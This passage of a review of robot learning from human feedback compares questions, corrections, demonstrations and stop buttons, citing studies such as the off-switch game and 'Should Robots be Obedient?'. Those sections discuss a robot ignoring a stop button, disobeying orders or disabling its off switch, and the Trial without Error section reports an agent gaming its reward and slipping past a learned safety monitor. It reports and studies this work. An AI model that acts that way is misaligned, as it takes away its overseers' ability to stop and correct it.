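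"HG-DAgger: Interactive Imitation Learning with Human Experts" tested the methods on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. The car first learned from 10,000 examples of human driving, then from up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and departures from the road faster and more steadily than DAgger or ordinary imitation. In the last round, HG-DAgger collected fewer examples than planned because the car had stopped getting into dangerous situations.

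Counting examples leaves out most of the driver's work, since the driver also had to watch the car when it was driving well. In the tests on a real car, a second person monitored safety throughout. Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method where people cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

### Letting the robot request a takeover

The robot can also decide when the person should take over. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has it request help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. The robot treats a situation as unfamiliar if several trained versions of its controller disagree about what to do, and as risky if it estimates a low chance of completing the task from there. The person sets how often the robot may ask, such as at 1% of timesteps, and the robot chooses its thresholds for unfamiliarity and risk to match.

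The researchers define the person's burden as

burden = number of takeovers × (time lost in switching + actions per takeover)

and count time in steps of one action each. Ten people then supervised three simulated robots that had to thread rings onto pegs. When the robots decided when to request help, participants played a card-matching game in between. With HG-DAgger they had no time for the game because they had to watch all three robots. The comparison included two older methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, which request help when the robot's action would probably differ from the person's.

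| Method | Who decides | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | person | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | none (no game) |
| SafeDAgger | robot | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | robot | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

If each switch takes five timesteps, the burden is 219 for ThriftyDAgger and 251 for HG-DAgger. The gap looks small because the formula leaves out time spent watching the robots, which was all 350 timesteps with HG-DAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, participants could do something else for much of that time. On the NASA questionnaire, they reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger also freed people from watching, but it interrupted them 22 times, so letting the robot decide when to ask for help is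 useful only if it chooses those times well.

Training a single robot took more work from the person with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger needed fewer takeovers per attempt (0.88 compared with 1.49), but each lasted much longer, so the person performed 43.6 actions instead of 20.3. By the researchers' formula, ThriftyDAgger would be less work only if each switch of control counted as more than 38 timesteps. But the robot trained with it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger.

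More recent work also uses the timing of takeovers as evidence. Korkmaz and Bıyık introduced MILE in 2025. It assumes that people step in when their own action would be better than the one they expect from the robot by more than some margin. Wang and Fitzgerald adapted MILE to their data and found that it inferred people's goals less accurately than their own combined method, especially for people who were not in the training data. They had to change MILE to learn values instead of actions, so this was not a direct test of the original.

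### What live feedback offers that questions do not

People giving live feedback respond to the motion in front of them. They can feel how close the arm comes and hear how loud it is, and they don't spend time on how the robot should move around laptops if there is no laptop on the table. With questions, somebody has to decide in advance which situations to show.

A user may also push the robot to correct something it has no feature for. Suppose the arm tilts the cup and the user turns the robot's wrist to level it. If the robot tracks only distance from the laptop and from the person, the push changes neither, and the update rule adds zero to both weights. The robot goes back to tilting the cup, and the user has to push again. If the push also moves the arm away from the person, the robot learns that distance from the person matters. Updating one weight at a time does not help, because neither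 weight represents tilt.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this either, because the robot compares its explanations with each other without considering that they may all be wrong. If the robot also checks how well its best explanation fits, as in their later work with the coffee cup, a push is more informative than an answer to a question, because a user who levels the cup shows the robot exactly what was wrong. A choice between two paths cannot show this.

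With corrections and ratings, the robot gets feedback only on what it happens to do. If it always goes around the person, a user who doesn't need the detour may not bother to push it onto the shorter route. The robot would then keep delivering coffee by the longer route, although one question comparing the two could show which the user prefers.

As the robot improves, the person also spends more time watching for each live correction they make. In the shape-sorting study, people typically made their first correction 13 to 15 seconds into a motion, so 64 trials took at least 14 minutes to watch. With about 20 corrections, that is about 40 seconds of watching per correction, twice as long as a 20-second question. If the robot needed only one correction in 64 trials, the person would still have to watch for 14 minutes to give it. The extra time is a small burden if they would be sitting at the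 table anyway, but a considerable one if they have to stay in the room just for the robot. A robot that asks questions can stop once it has learned enough, and the person can leave.

A more serious drawback is that the robot may behave badly before the user corrects it. If the user reacts late, as most people did with the shapes, the cup may be over the laptop before they touch the arm. A robot could use questions to settle the preferences that are dangerous to get wrong and leave the rest to corrections. Methods such as the one in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) can learn from both.

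## Questions compared with watching the robot with a stop button

A stop button is the simplest form of live feedback. The person can press it without knowing what the robot should have done, and they don't have to push the arm onto a better path or take over its controls. But a press gives the robot little to learn from, and the person may have to watch for a long time before they need the button.

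### What a press tells the robot

Jeon and colleagues call switching a robot off "a very sparse signal". A press shows only that the motion was worse than halting on the spot. Suppose the coffee robot starts along the straight path, and the user can halt it before it reaches the laptop or the person. Halting keeps the cup clear of both but leaves the user without coffee, which loses them a point. Halting is then one point better than the straight path for a user who cares about both obstacles, one point worse for a user who cares about neither, and just as good for a user who cares about only one.

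The straight path and the detour around both differ by the same amounts. Watching this one trip with a stop button therefore provides the same 0.486 bits as asking the user to choose between those two paths, compared with 0.714 bits for a question about the laptop alone. For users who answer a clear question correctly 95% of the time, the robot's belief changes as follows:

| What happens | Both | Laptop only | Person only | Neither |
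|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The user presses stop | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Silence, and the user was watching | 0.1% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Silence, with a 50% chance that the user was watching | 17% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Silence, and the user was not watching | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

After the user presses the stop button, the robot is almost certain that it should avoid something, but it has to guess what. The timing may help. If the user presses the button just as the cup nears the laptop, the laptop is the more likely reason, but people react late, and the person at the table may be sitting right behind the laptop. The user may also have pressed it for a reason that isn't on the robot's list, such as a tilting cup or a ringing phone.

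The robot can learn slightly more if the user had other ways to respond because, as Jeon and colleagues point out, the choice of feedback is itself evidence. A user who pressed the stop button when they could have nudged the arm probably thought a nudge would not be enough.

Silence is harder to interpret than a press of the stop button because the user may not be watching. If the robot assumes that the user is watching when they are reading a message, one uneventful trip cuts its probability of "both" from 25% to 0.1%. It would then need strong evidence to recover from a mistake that the user doesn't know they made. A press doesn't raise this problem because, accidents aside, only somebody who is watching presses the button.

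### The off-switch game

The stop button may also help the robot in ways other than teaching it something for next time. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action but is unsure what it is worth to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a result of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

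Suppose the action is worth 10 points with probability 0.8 and −30 points with probability 0.2. Acting at once gives an average of 8 − 6 = 2 points. If the robot waits and the person always knows which case it is, they allow the good action and switch the robot off before the bad one. Waiting therefore gives an average of 8 points, 6 more than acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person always chooses correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the person's decision carries information about the action's worth. If the robot were instead switched off at random, waiting could not beat the better of the other two options.

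For a person who makes mistakes, and a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, the result is

gain from waiting = variance × average slope − size of the average worth × P(person overrules the robot)

The variance measures how unsure the robot is about the action's worth. The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its worth rises. The last term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled its best guess at random. Waiting therefore helps if the robot is unsure and the person's decisions track what the action is worth, but not if the robot is confident and the person is erratic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach. In the numerical example, a toddler who pressed the switch at random half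 of the time would lower the expected result from 2 points to 1.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, making the robot less sure of itself so that it would always accept being switched off also made it less useful. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty did more harm to its performance when it had more actions to choose from.

The game differs from ordinary stop-button monitoring in two ways that favour the button. The robot in the game waits for a decision, as it would if a user had to approve a plan before the motion starts, whereas a real robot with a stop button keeps moving unless somebody presses it. The person in the game also errs mostly when little is at stake, but somebody who is looking the other way can miss a serious accident as easily as a trivial one.

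Another limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name is that the robot in their game can learn what the action is worth only from the person's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. Preference questions are one such source, so the proof does not automatically cover a robot that can also ask them.

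### Should the robot ever ignore the button?

If a person sometimes presses the stop button by mistake, a robot that is confident about what the person wants has a reason to continue despite the press. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for orders in general. At each step, a person orders the robot to take an action. The paper considers a robot that always obeys and another that estimates what the person wants from all the orders so far. The second robot takes the best action according to its estimate, even if the person has just ordered a different one.

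If the second robot has the right model of the person, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better if the person makes mistakes. An obedient robot can never do better than the person's judgement allows. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the second robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because the orders are less reliable evidence of what the person wants.

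The condition that the robot has the right model is important. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot whose model is missing features disobeys more than it should, and can end up doing worse than one that obeys blindly. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more than it would with the correct ones, but still does better than one that obeys blindly.

The tilting cup shows how a missing feature leads a robot to disobey. Suppose the arm has gone around both obstacles and only has to set the cup down, but the cup is tilting and the user presses stop. The robot's list of possible users doesn't account for tilt, so for every user on it, finishing is better than halting. A robot that relied on this list would treat the press as a mistake and spill the coffee.

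Suppose the robot believes that an action is good with probability 0.99, and the action is again worth 10 points if good and −30 if bad. The person watching misses 40% of bad actions and wrongly stops 5% of good ones.

| If the action is really good with probability | Robot ignores the button | Robot obeys the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 5.2 |

If the robot's belief is right, it gains 0.3 points by ignoring the button. If a missing feature has made it overconfident and the true probability is 0.8, it loses 3.2 points.

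Milli and colleagues propose a test for this kind of overconfidence. The robot obeys its first ten orders without exception. For each order, it finds the reward function that best explains that order alone, and checks whether this function would have led it to the same action. The actions would nearly always match if the robot had the right features, so if they often differ, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

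They advise aiming eventually for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, and erring on the side of obedience until then. The case for obedience is even stronger with a stop button, since halting a robot arm on a table usually does little harm. It makes sense to wire the button so that it works whatever the robot has inferred about the person.

### A watcher or a question?

The action worth 10 or −30 points also gives a way to compare a stop button with a question. Suppose the robot asks beforehand whether the person wants the action, acts only if they say yes, and gets the right answer 95% of the time, whether the action is worth 10 or −30. Suppose also that a person watching the robot never stops a good action, always stops a bad one before it does any harm, and loses no points for the time spent watching.

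| Method | From good actions | From bad actions | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without a check | 8.0 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| Perfect veto | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Watcher who misses 40% of bad actions | 8.0 | −2.4 | 5.6 |
| Question with 95% correct answers | 7.6 | −0.3 | 7.3 |

A watcher who misses a share m of the bad actions is worth 8 − 6m points. This equals the question's 7.3 points when m is about 12%, so the watcher is better than the question only if they miss less than that. If the person answers correctly only 90% of the time, the question is worth 6.6 points, and the watcher can miss up to 23% of bad actions before the question does better.

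The assumptions favor the watcher. A watcher who wrongly halts 5% of good actions loses 0.4 points, and the break-even miss rate falls from 12% to 5%. At that rate, the watcher is exactly as accurate as the person who answers the question. A false alarm does less harm if the robot can resume, but more if the coffee has gone cold by then.

If the robot does more than 3.5 points of harm before each stop, even a watcher who misses nothing is no better than the question. For example, if the watcher presses the button in time to prevent most of the damage but the robot still does 5 points of harm, a watcher who misses nothing is worth only 7 points.

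Whether watching or answering takes more of the person's time depends on how often the robot does the job. Suppose we deduct 0.1 points for every ten seconds of attention, the robot's motion lasts ten seconds, and a question shows two such motions one after the other. For a single trip, watching takes less time than answering, and the break-even point rises to 13%. If one answer holds for ten trips but the watcher has to sit through all of them, the break-even point falls to 10%. This assumes that the robot learns nothing from a stop. If it did learn, stopping it on the first trip could prevent the problem on the other nine.

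If watchers made mistakes as often as the people who supervised the shape-sorting arm in the previous section, watching would be worth 7.2 points (at the rates for the weak robot) or 7.0 (for the competent one), slightly less than the question. Those participants' job differed from watching a household robot that rarely goes wrong, because they pushed the arm instead of stopping it, knew that the mistake would come near the end of a short motion, and had something to do every few minutes.

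### How long people can keep watching

Psychologists call this kind of watching vigilance, and they have studied it since the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Norman Mackworth began investigating in 1943 why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Most later studies of how vigilance changes over time have found a similar pattern.

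Researchers disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may still notice it but want to be surer before they respond. Some recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review found this caution, together with lapses of attention, to be the more dependable cause. Such caution would make somebody at a stop button press too late. In the example above, missing a bad action loses 30 points and halting a good one loses 10, so the watcher should press as soon as the chance of a bad action passes 25%, before they are fairly sure.

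In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied the early findings to factories and aircraft. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails. Operators pay even less attention if the machine has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staging extra failures to keep operators alert is also a mistake, because they stop trusting the system.

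Bainbridge was mainly concerned with operators who have to diagnose a fault and take over by hand, which requires skills that fade without practice. Pressing a stop button takes much less skill, but the person still has to notice the problem in time, and people get worse at that when nothing is happening.

Recent work with automated vehicles only partly supports this. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 people supervise a simulated aircraft autopilot for about 90 minutes. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot changed a setting such as speed or altitude, and participants had to judge whether the change followed a rule. They reacted more slowly after longer waits, but even the longest wait was far shorter than the time between mistakes by a good household robot. The task was also harder than spotting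 a spill, since participants had to remember the previous change.

The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements and could use them to predict reaction times better than chance. A robot with a camera might use these movements to judge whether a user's silence means anything. But better-than-chance prediction is weak evidence that a silent user approves of having hot coffee near their laptop.

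Many new cars can control their own speed and lane position while the driver monitors them. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes this as a change from operator to supervisor. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* compared driving with automation against a strong control condition, and its mixed results suggest less fatigue than online videos and some earlier research had implied. But it also notes that one of the most commonly reported effects of automation is that drivers do other things more often, which slows them down when they have to take control. A robot's stop button has the same problem, because a user who is awake but reading the news isn't watching for when to press it.

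*How Can I Trust You?* hypothesizes that drivers monitor an automated car more closely right after it fails, and gradually less as it works reliably again. If this also applies to robots at home, people would watch them most closely just after an accident.

### Watching is work

Watching a robot can be hard work, even for someone who never presses the stop button. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence that people report a high workload during vigilance tasks, and that it rises as the task becomes harder. Such tasks also leave people less engaged and more distressed. Measurements of blood flow in the brain are consistent with these reports, showing changes that accompany the decline in performance.

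The workload of watching may be moderate in some cases. *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress* (2004) found mid-range overall scores on the NASA questionnaire for a 40-minute task in which people watched or listened for changes in how long a signal lasted, though frustration rose steadily throughout. Overall scores were lower for the questions and demonstrations in Merker and colleagues' coffee studies, so watching could well be more taxing than either. The people, tasks and durations differed too much to be sure, and no study described here has had the same people answer questions and guard a robot's stop button.

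Long sessions of questions are tiring too, but the user has to respond to each one, and if their mind wanders, the robot can wait or show the options again. The user can also take a break without risk, because the robot isn't acting yet.

### Four hours to make a simple game safe

A person might need to watch only until software can take over. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this with programs that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. In Pong, for example, the program's paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over from them.

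Two of the researchers did the watching, which lasted four to four and a half hours per game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the program then learned the game without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where it had to avoid dying on the first level, the combination cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

In Road Runner, the program learned that it could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames, until the program learned to wait to be caught in the top corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. Some of the human labels used to train the Blocker were wrong, even though the people who made them while watching had designed the experiment. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting these mistakes, the retrained Blocker let through about a twentieth as many deaths.

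Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The middle number was small because the untrained program kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it tried only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can fall off ledges, the researchers expect a person would have to watch for at least a year.

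These are extrapolations from games, and robots that learn from fewer attempts would need less supervision. But Saunders and colleagues warn that a program which quickly learns to avoid catastrophes can need watching for longer, because it gives the Blocker fewer examples to learn from. A person therefore learns and teaches less in each hour spent watching a safer robot.

One proposal for saving time is to let the person take breaks while the program is far from danger. Where the task allows it, the program could hold back any unfamiliar action and send it to the person, who decides later whether it was safe. The person is then answering a question instead of guarding a stop button. Since nobody is watching the robot's other actions, a robot that uses this method has to recognise every new danger as new.

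The researchers also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, which may not always be possible in a home. Losing a point in Pong did not qualify, because the decisive mistake often came hundreds of frames earlier. Stopping a robot arm can also come too late. If the robot has filled the cup to the brim, halting it halfway across the table may itself cause the spill.

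### What only a stop can catch

Questions can prevent a robot from doing what it wrongly believes the user wants, but they can't prevent a motor from failing or a child from reaching across the table, because neither has anything to do with the user's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may lack some fact about the world that the person knows, and so choose an action that the person knows would be disastrous.

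In the example with 10 and −30 points, suppose 1% of the robot's motions involve a fault that loses another 300 points, such as the arm swinging into somebody. The robot that asks first goes on to act 77% of the time, so it loses an average of 2.3 points to faults, and its expected result falls from 7.3 to 5.0. Asking more questions would not recover any of this loss. A watcher who missed 40% of the faults would still save about 1.4 points.

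A stop button also covers concerns that nobody thought to ask about. A user who has never mentioned tilt can see the coffee reach the rim and press the button without explaining why. The robot would have to ask afterwards to learn from this.

A stop button can work only as fast as a person reacts. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and reliable automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds. A robot arm could halt automatically when it senses an unexpected force, leaving the button for problems its sensors do not detect. She says machines that cannot safely stop, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilised instead. A coffee robot cannot safely stop during the few seconds when the cup is over the laptop, so its stop button should probably make the arm move the cup clear before stopping.

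## Choosing and combining methods for a given job

The owner of a coffee robot might guide the arm once by hand, answer a few questions on a phone, push the arm when it strays and keep a stop button within reach. To use all of this, the robot has to combine different kinds of evidence and decide which to ask for next. It may also have to decide that a job is not worth learning and leave it to the person.

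### One belief for every kind of feedback

Jeon and colleagues treat everything a person does as a noisy choice from a set of options, so the robot can combine different kinds of feedback. For each kind, the robot needs the set of options the person had and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot trajectories. Only trajectories have a reward, so the robot has to translate a push or a sentence into trajectories before scoring it.

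Demonstrations and preference questions need no translation, because the person has already chosen a trajectory. Other kinds of feedback do:

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What the robot takes it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| pushes the arm | any other push | the planned path, bent to pass through the new point |
| says "keep away from the laptop" | given another instruction | all trajectories that keep away from it, each equally likely |
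| leaves a carpet spotless | left the room in another state | the past behaviour that would have led to this state |
| writes a draft reward function | written another draft | what the robot does with that draft in the training scenes |

A robot can infer what people want even when nobody has tried to teach it anything. If people can reach a door by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet has no marks on it, they have probably been avoiding it. The robot can infer that it should avoid the carpet too.

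After the translation, the choice model gives the probability of each piece of feedback under each reward function, and the robot multiplies them:

P(all feedback | reward function) = P(demonstration | reward function) × P(answer | reward function) × P(push | reward function) × …

Bayes' rule then turns the product into a single belief. Multiplying assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is fixed, so a mistake in one does not make the same mistake more likely in the next. Several demonstrations by someone who never thinks about the laptop would violate this assumption.

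Jeon and colleagues illustrate the combination with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 possible sets of weights. A draft reward function that worked in two training scenes ruled out many of them, but some of the rest still produced bad paths in two new scenes. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining set of weights produced the right path in all four scenes. (The researchers supplied the feedback themselves, so this shows how the method works, not how well people would do with it.)

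### Why each kind needs its own rationality coefficient

A person may give some kinds of feedback more reliably than others. Suppose the coffee user cares about the person at the table and answers clear questions correctly 95% of the time, but gets each feature right in only 70% of demonstrations because the arm is hard to steer. These figures correspond to rationality coefficients of about 5.9 and 1.7. The user gives one demonstration that passes close to the person, then answers a question by saying that the cup should be kept away from them.

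A robot with the correct coefficients gives the answer more weight than the demonstration and puts the probability that the user cares about the person at 89%. A robot that uses one coefficient for both puts it at 50%, whatever the coefficient's size, because the demonstration and the answer cancel out exactly. If the user had given three such demonstrations before answering, the robot with the correct coefficients would put the probability at 60%. A robot that used 5.9 throughout would put it at 0.3% and would need two more answers to get back to even odds.

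In simulations and tests with real people, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating how rational people are can severely damage what the robot learns. Estimating the rationality coefficient from real data for each kind of feedback improved learning, even when people made systematic mistakes that the choice model does not describe.

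They also found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even if the coefficient is the same for both. This is probably because an erratic demonstrator may produce any of a huge number of trajectories, most of which reveal little, while a question can let the person compare two very informative ones.

A person's choice of which kind of feedback to give is also evidence, and it needs its own rationality coefficient. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a person could either correct a robot near a patch of lava or switch it off. The robot could rule out more reward functions when it took that choice into account. But if the simulated person chose at random and the robot assumed there was a reason, its belief ended up far from where it should have been. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption for people who are poor at choosing.

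### Information per minute

With one belief for everything, the robot can calculate the expected information gain of a demonstration in the same way as that of a question. Jeon and colleagues propose asking for whichever kind gains most. They mention that kinds of feedback differ in cost and that a designer could include this, but they don't work it out. The simplest way is to divide:

score = expected information gain ÷ cost to the person

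Suppose that the cost is the person's time and that the robot expects the following:

| Next step | Information | Time | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 3 bits | 4 min | 0.75 |
| Question, ready at once | 0.7 bits | 30 s | 1.4 |
| Question after a 45-second wait | 0.7 bits | 1 min 15 s | 0.56 |
| Second demonstration | 1 bit | 4 min | 0.25 |

The robot should start with a question if the person would wait less than 26 seconds for it, and with a demonstration if the wait would be longer. A question that is ready at once should therefore come first, even though a demonstration would give more than four times as much information. If each question takes 45 seconds to arrive, the robot should ask for one demonstration and then switch to questions despite the wait, because a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first. Composing questions in batches would cut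 the time to about three seconds each and bring a question back up to 1.27 bits per minute.

Starting with a question doesn't contradict the proof that demonstrations should come first. That proof compares two orders of the same demonstrations and questions, without accounting for time, whereas this robot may never need the demonstration.

The score looks only one step ahead, so the robot has to recalculate it after every answer. Eight instant questions would fit into the four minutes of a demonstration, but they would provide 5.6 bits only if each still gave 0.7. If the gain from a question fell below 0.375 bits, a demonstration worth 3 bits would become the better use of time. (By then it would probably be worth less than 3 bits, since it would repeat some of what the answers had shown.)

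A minute is also more of a burden with some methods than with others. For someone with a painful shoulder, a minute of guiding the robot's arm may be as bad as three minutes of watching, which would lower the figure for the first demonstration from 0.75 to 0.25. Someone who can read the newspaper while the robot composes a question may not mind the wait at all.

Choosing the question with the most bits per unit of cost always selects one, even when none is worth asking, so the robot still needs a rule for when to stop asking. If some of the information would not change what the robot does, a designer can replace bits in the numerator with the value of information.

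### Robots that choose the kind of feedback

Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations against comparisons in small grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. They simulated 50 reward functions and gave the robot ten rounds of feedback. The robot learned a lot from the first demonstrations but soon gained little from more of them. It learned more slowly from comparisons but eventually narrowed down the reward function further. A robot that could ask for either did better than one with only demonstrations, and needed fewer rounds than one with only comparisons.

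The robot generally chose demonstrations early and comparisons later, the order other researchers had already chosen by hand. However, the simulated people never made mistakes, and both kinds of feedback were treated as equally demanding to give. The robot also judged a comparison by the less helpful of its possible answers but a demonstration by its average result, which favoured demonstrations.

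In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) presented the first algorithm that optimises information gain across several kinds of interaction, such as demonstrations, corrections and preference questions. A designer can set a penalty for each kind to suit the place where the robot will work, and these penalties affect which kind the robot asks for. Fitzgerald and colleagues report that the algorithm performed robustly across tasks compared with the best existing methods.

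The best kind of feedback may also depend on where the robot is. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) describe a robot that knows how to do its job but not what damage it might do along the way, such as breaking a vase. It sorts situations into groups with similar features and asks more often in the groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks one of several formats, which include approving an action, correcting it, ranking two actions and demonstrating a safe one. Each format gets a score:

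score = P(person responds in this format) ÷ (mismatch × cost) + a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used

The probability matters because even a very informative format is useless if the person won't give feedback that way. The mismatch is how much the robot's predictions still differ from the feedback after training. Anand and Saisubramanian call the mismatch information gain and say that the robot maximises it, but their printed formula divides by it. Dividing makes some sense, because a format then scores well if the robot has learned from it.

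In four simulated tasks, the method caused the same amount of damage as the competing methods or less, but the extra care sometimes slowed the robot down. In the vase task, the average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored damage and 54 for one that knew exactly what to avoid.

Corrections alone also prevented damage after little feedback, but they need constant human guidance. Combining feedback formats usually helped, although the best order depended on the task. When the robot had to push a box, demonstrating safe actions worked better before corrections, but when it had to avoid vases, demonstrating them worked better afterward. All the users were simulated, and when they responded, their feedback was always immediate and accurate. The robot also knew in advance how much effort each format would take and how likely the person was to respond.

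### When a job is not worth learning

All of these methods assume that the robot should learn the job. But if somebody needs an odd-shaped vase moved once, moving it themselves may take less effort than teaching a robot. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, a planner for robots that face a series of jobs, such as sorting objects into bins. For each object, the robot can act, ask the person for a lesson in how to handle it, ask what they prefer, or leave the object to them. When it asks about preferences, the person picks from all the available options instead of comparing two.

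COIL treats this like the problem of deciding where to build warehouses. A lesson, like a warehouse, takes a lot of effort at first but can serve many later tasks, while a job the person does by hand serves only that task. COIL looks for the combination that covers every task on the list with the least effort. It asks about a preference if the answer is likely to save at least as much effort as asking takes.

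In most of the experiments, a task cost 10 if the robot did it and 80 if the person did, and a preference request cost 20. A lesson cost 50, 100 or 200, depending on how hard the person found teaching. If one lesson and one request are enough for all objects of the same kind, the total costs are:

| Times the object appears | Person does it | Robot learns (lesson costs 50) | Robot learns (lesson costs 100) | Robot learns (lesson costs 200) |
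|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 130 | 230 |
| 2 | 160 | 90 | 140 | 240 |
| 3 | 240 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 4 | 320 | 110 | 160 | 260 |

A person should therefore teach the robot about any object that will appear at least twice if they find teaching moderately hard, or at least four times if they find it very hard.

Vats and colleagues compared COIL with a planner that asked about preferences whenever it was unsure, and with one they designed, inspired by INQUIRE, to maximise information gain. In a simulated world with 15 objects, when each lesson cost 100, COIL's average total cost was 840, compared with 893 and 974 for the other two. When lessons cost 50, all three had the same total. When lessons cost 200, COIL left 13 of the 15 objects to the person, and its total cost was not significantly lower than that of the planner that asked when unsure.

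The gap was much larger in a simulation where some lessons could not succeed. A robot arm had to pack 30 objects, including mugs that were too wide for its gripper. After a failed lesson, COIL lowered its estimate of the next one's chance of success, and it soon left the mugs to the person. With each lesson counted as 100, COIL's total was 1,722, compared with 1,940 for a version that did not adjust its estimate. The information-gain planner's total was 3,839 because it asked for a lesson for every object, which wasted much of the person's time.

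On a real conveyor belt with 20 objects per run, COIL's average total was 870, 19% lower than the 1,075 for the planner that asked when unsure. The paper gives the saving as 23%, which is about how much higher the other planner's total was than COIL's. COIL made 1.5 preference requests per run and the other planner made 14, often about objects that it then left to the person. These averages leave out a run in which the robot failed to learn how to pick up a shiny white mug. In that run, COIL left 19 of the 20 objects to the person.

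The researchers chose the units for these savings and did not measure how much effort real people put in. On the conveyor, a trained program rather than a person gave the lessons. Even in the successful runs, the person had to handle about 12 of the 20 objects, which a user who wants to avoid sorting might not consider a success. COIL also needs the list of tasks in advance and assumes that preferences don't change.

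### Whether a mixture teaches better

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey studied a robot arm that learns from demonstrations, corrections and preferences without being given a list of features. Their method treats what the person showed as better than slightly distorted copies of it, and trains neural networks on these comparisons and on the person's rankings.

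The first test of the mixture used 15 simulated people, who each gave six pieces of feedback per task. The robot learned better from two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings than from six pieces of one kind or three each of two kinds. This is the cleanest evidence for mixing, because only the feedback changed, not the learning method.

Fifteen real people then taught a robot arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup low over a table, keeping away from the user, or scooping and pouring. Each person taught the task to four versions of the robot, again with six inputs per version.

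| Robot | What people gave it | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Unified method | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 rankings | 10 min |
| Imitation with corrections | 6 demonstrations | 10 min |
| Adversarial reward learning | 6 demonstrations | over 15 min |
| Method developed for Atari games | 2 demonstrations, 4 rankings | over 15 min |

The two robots that received six demonstrations could also have learned from corrections. But after two demonstrations, their behaviour was still so far off that participants preferred to show them the whole task again.

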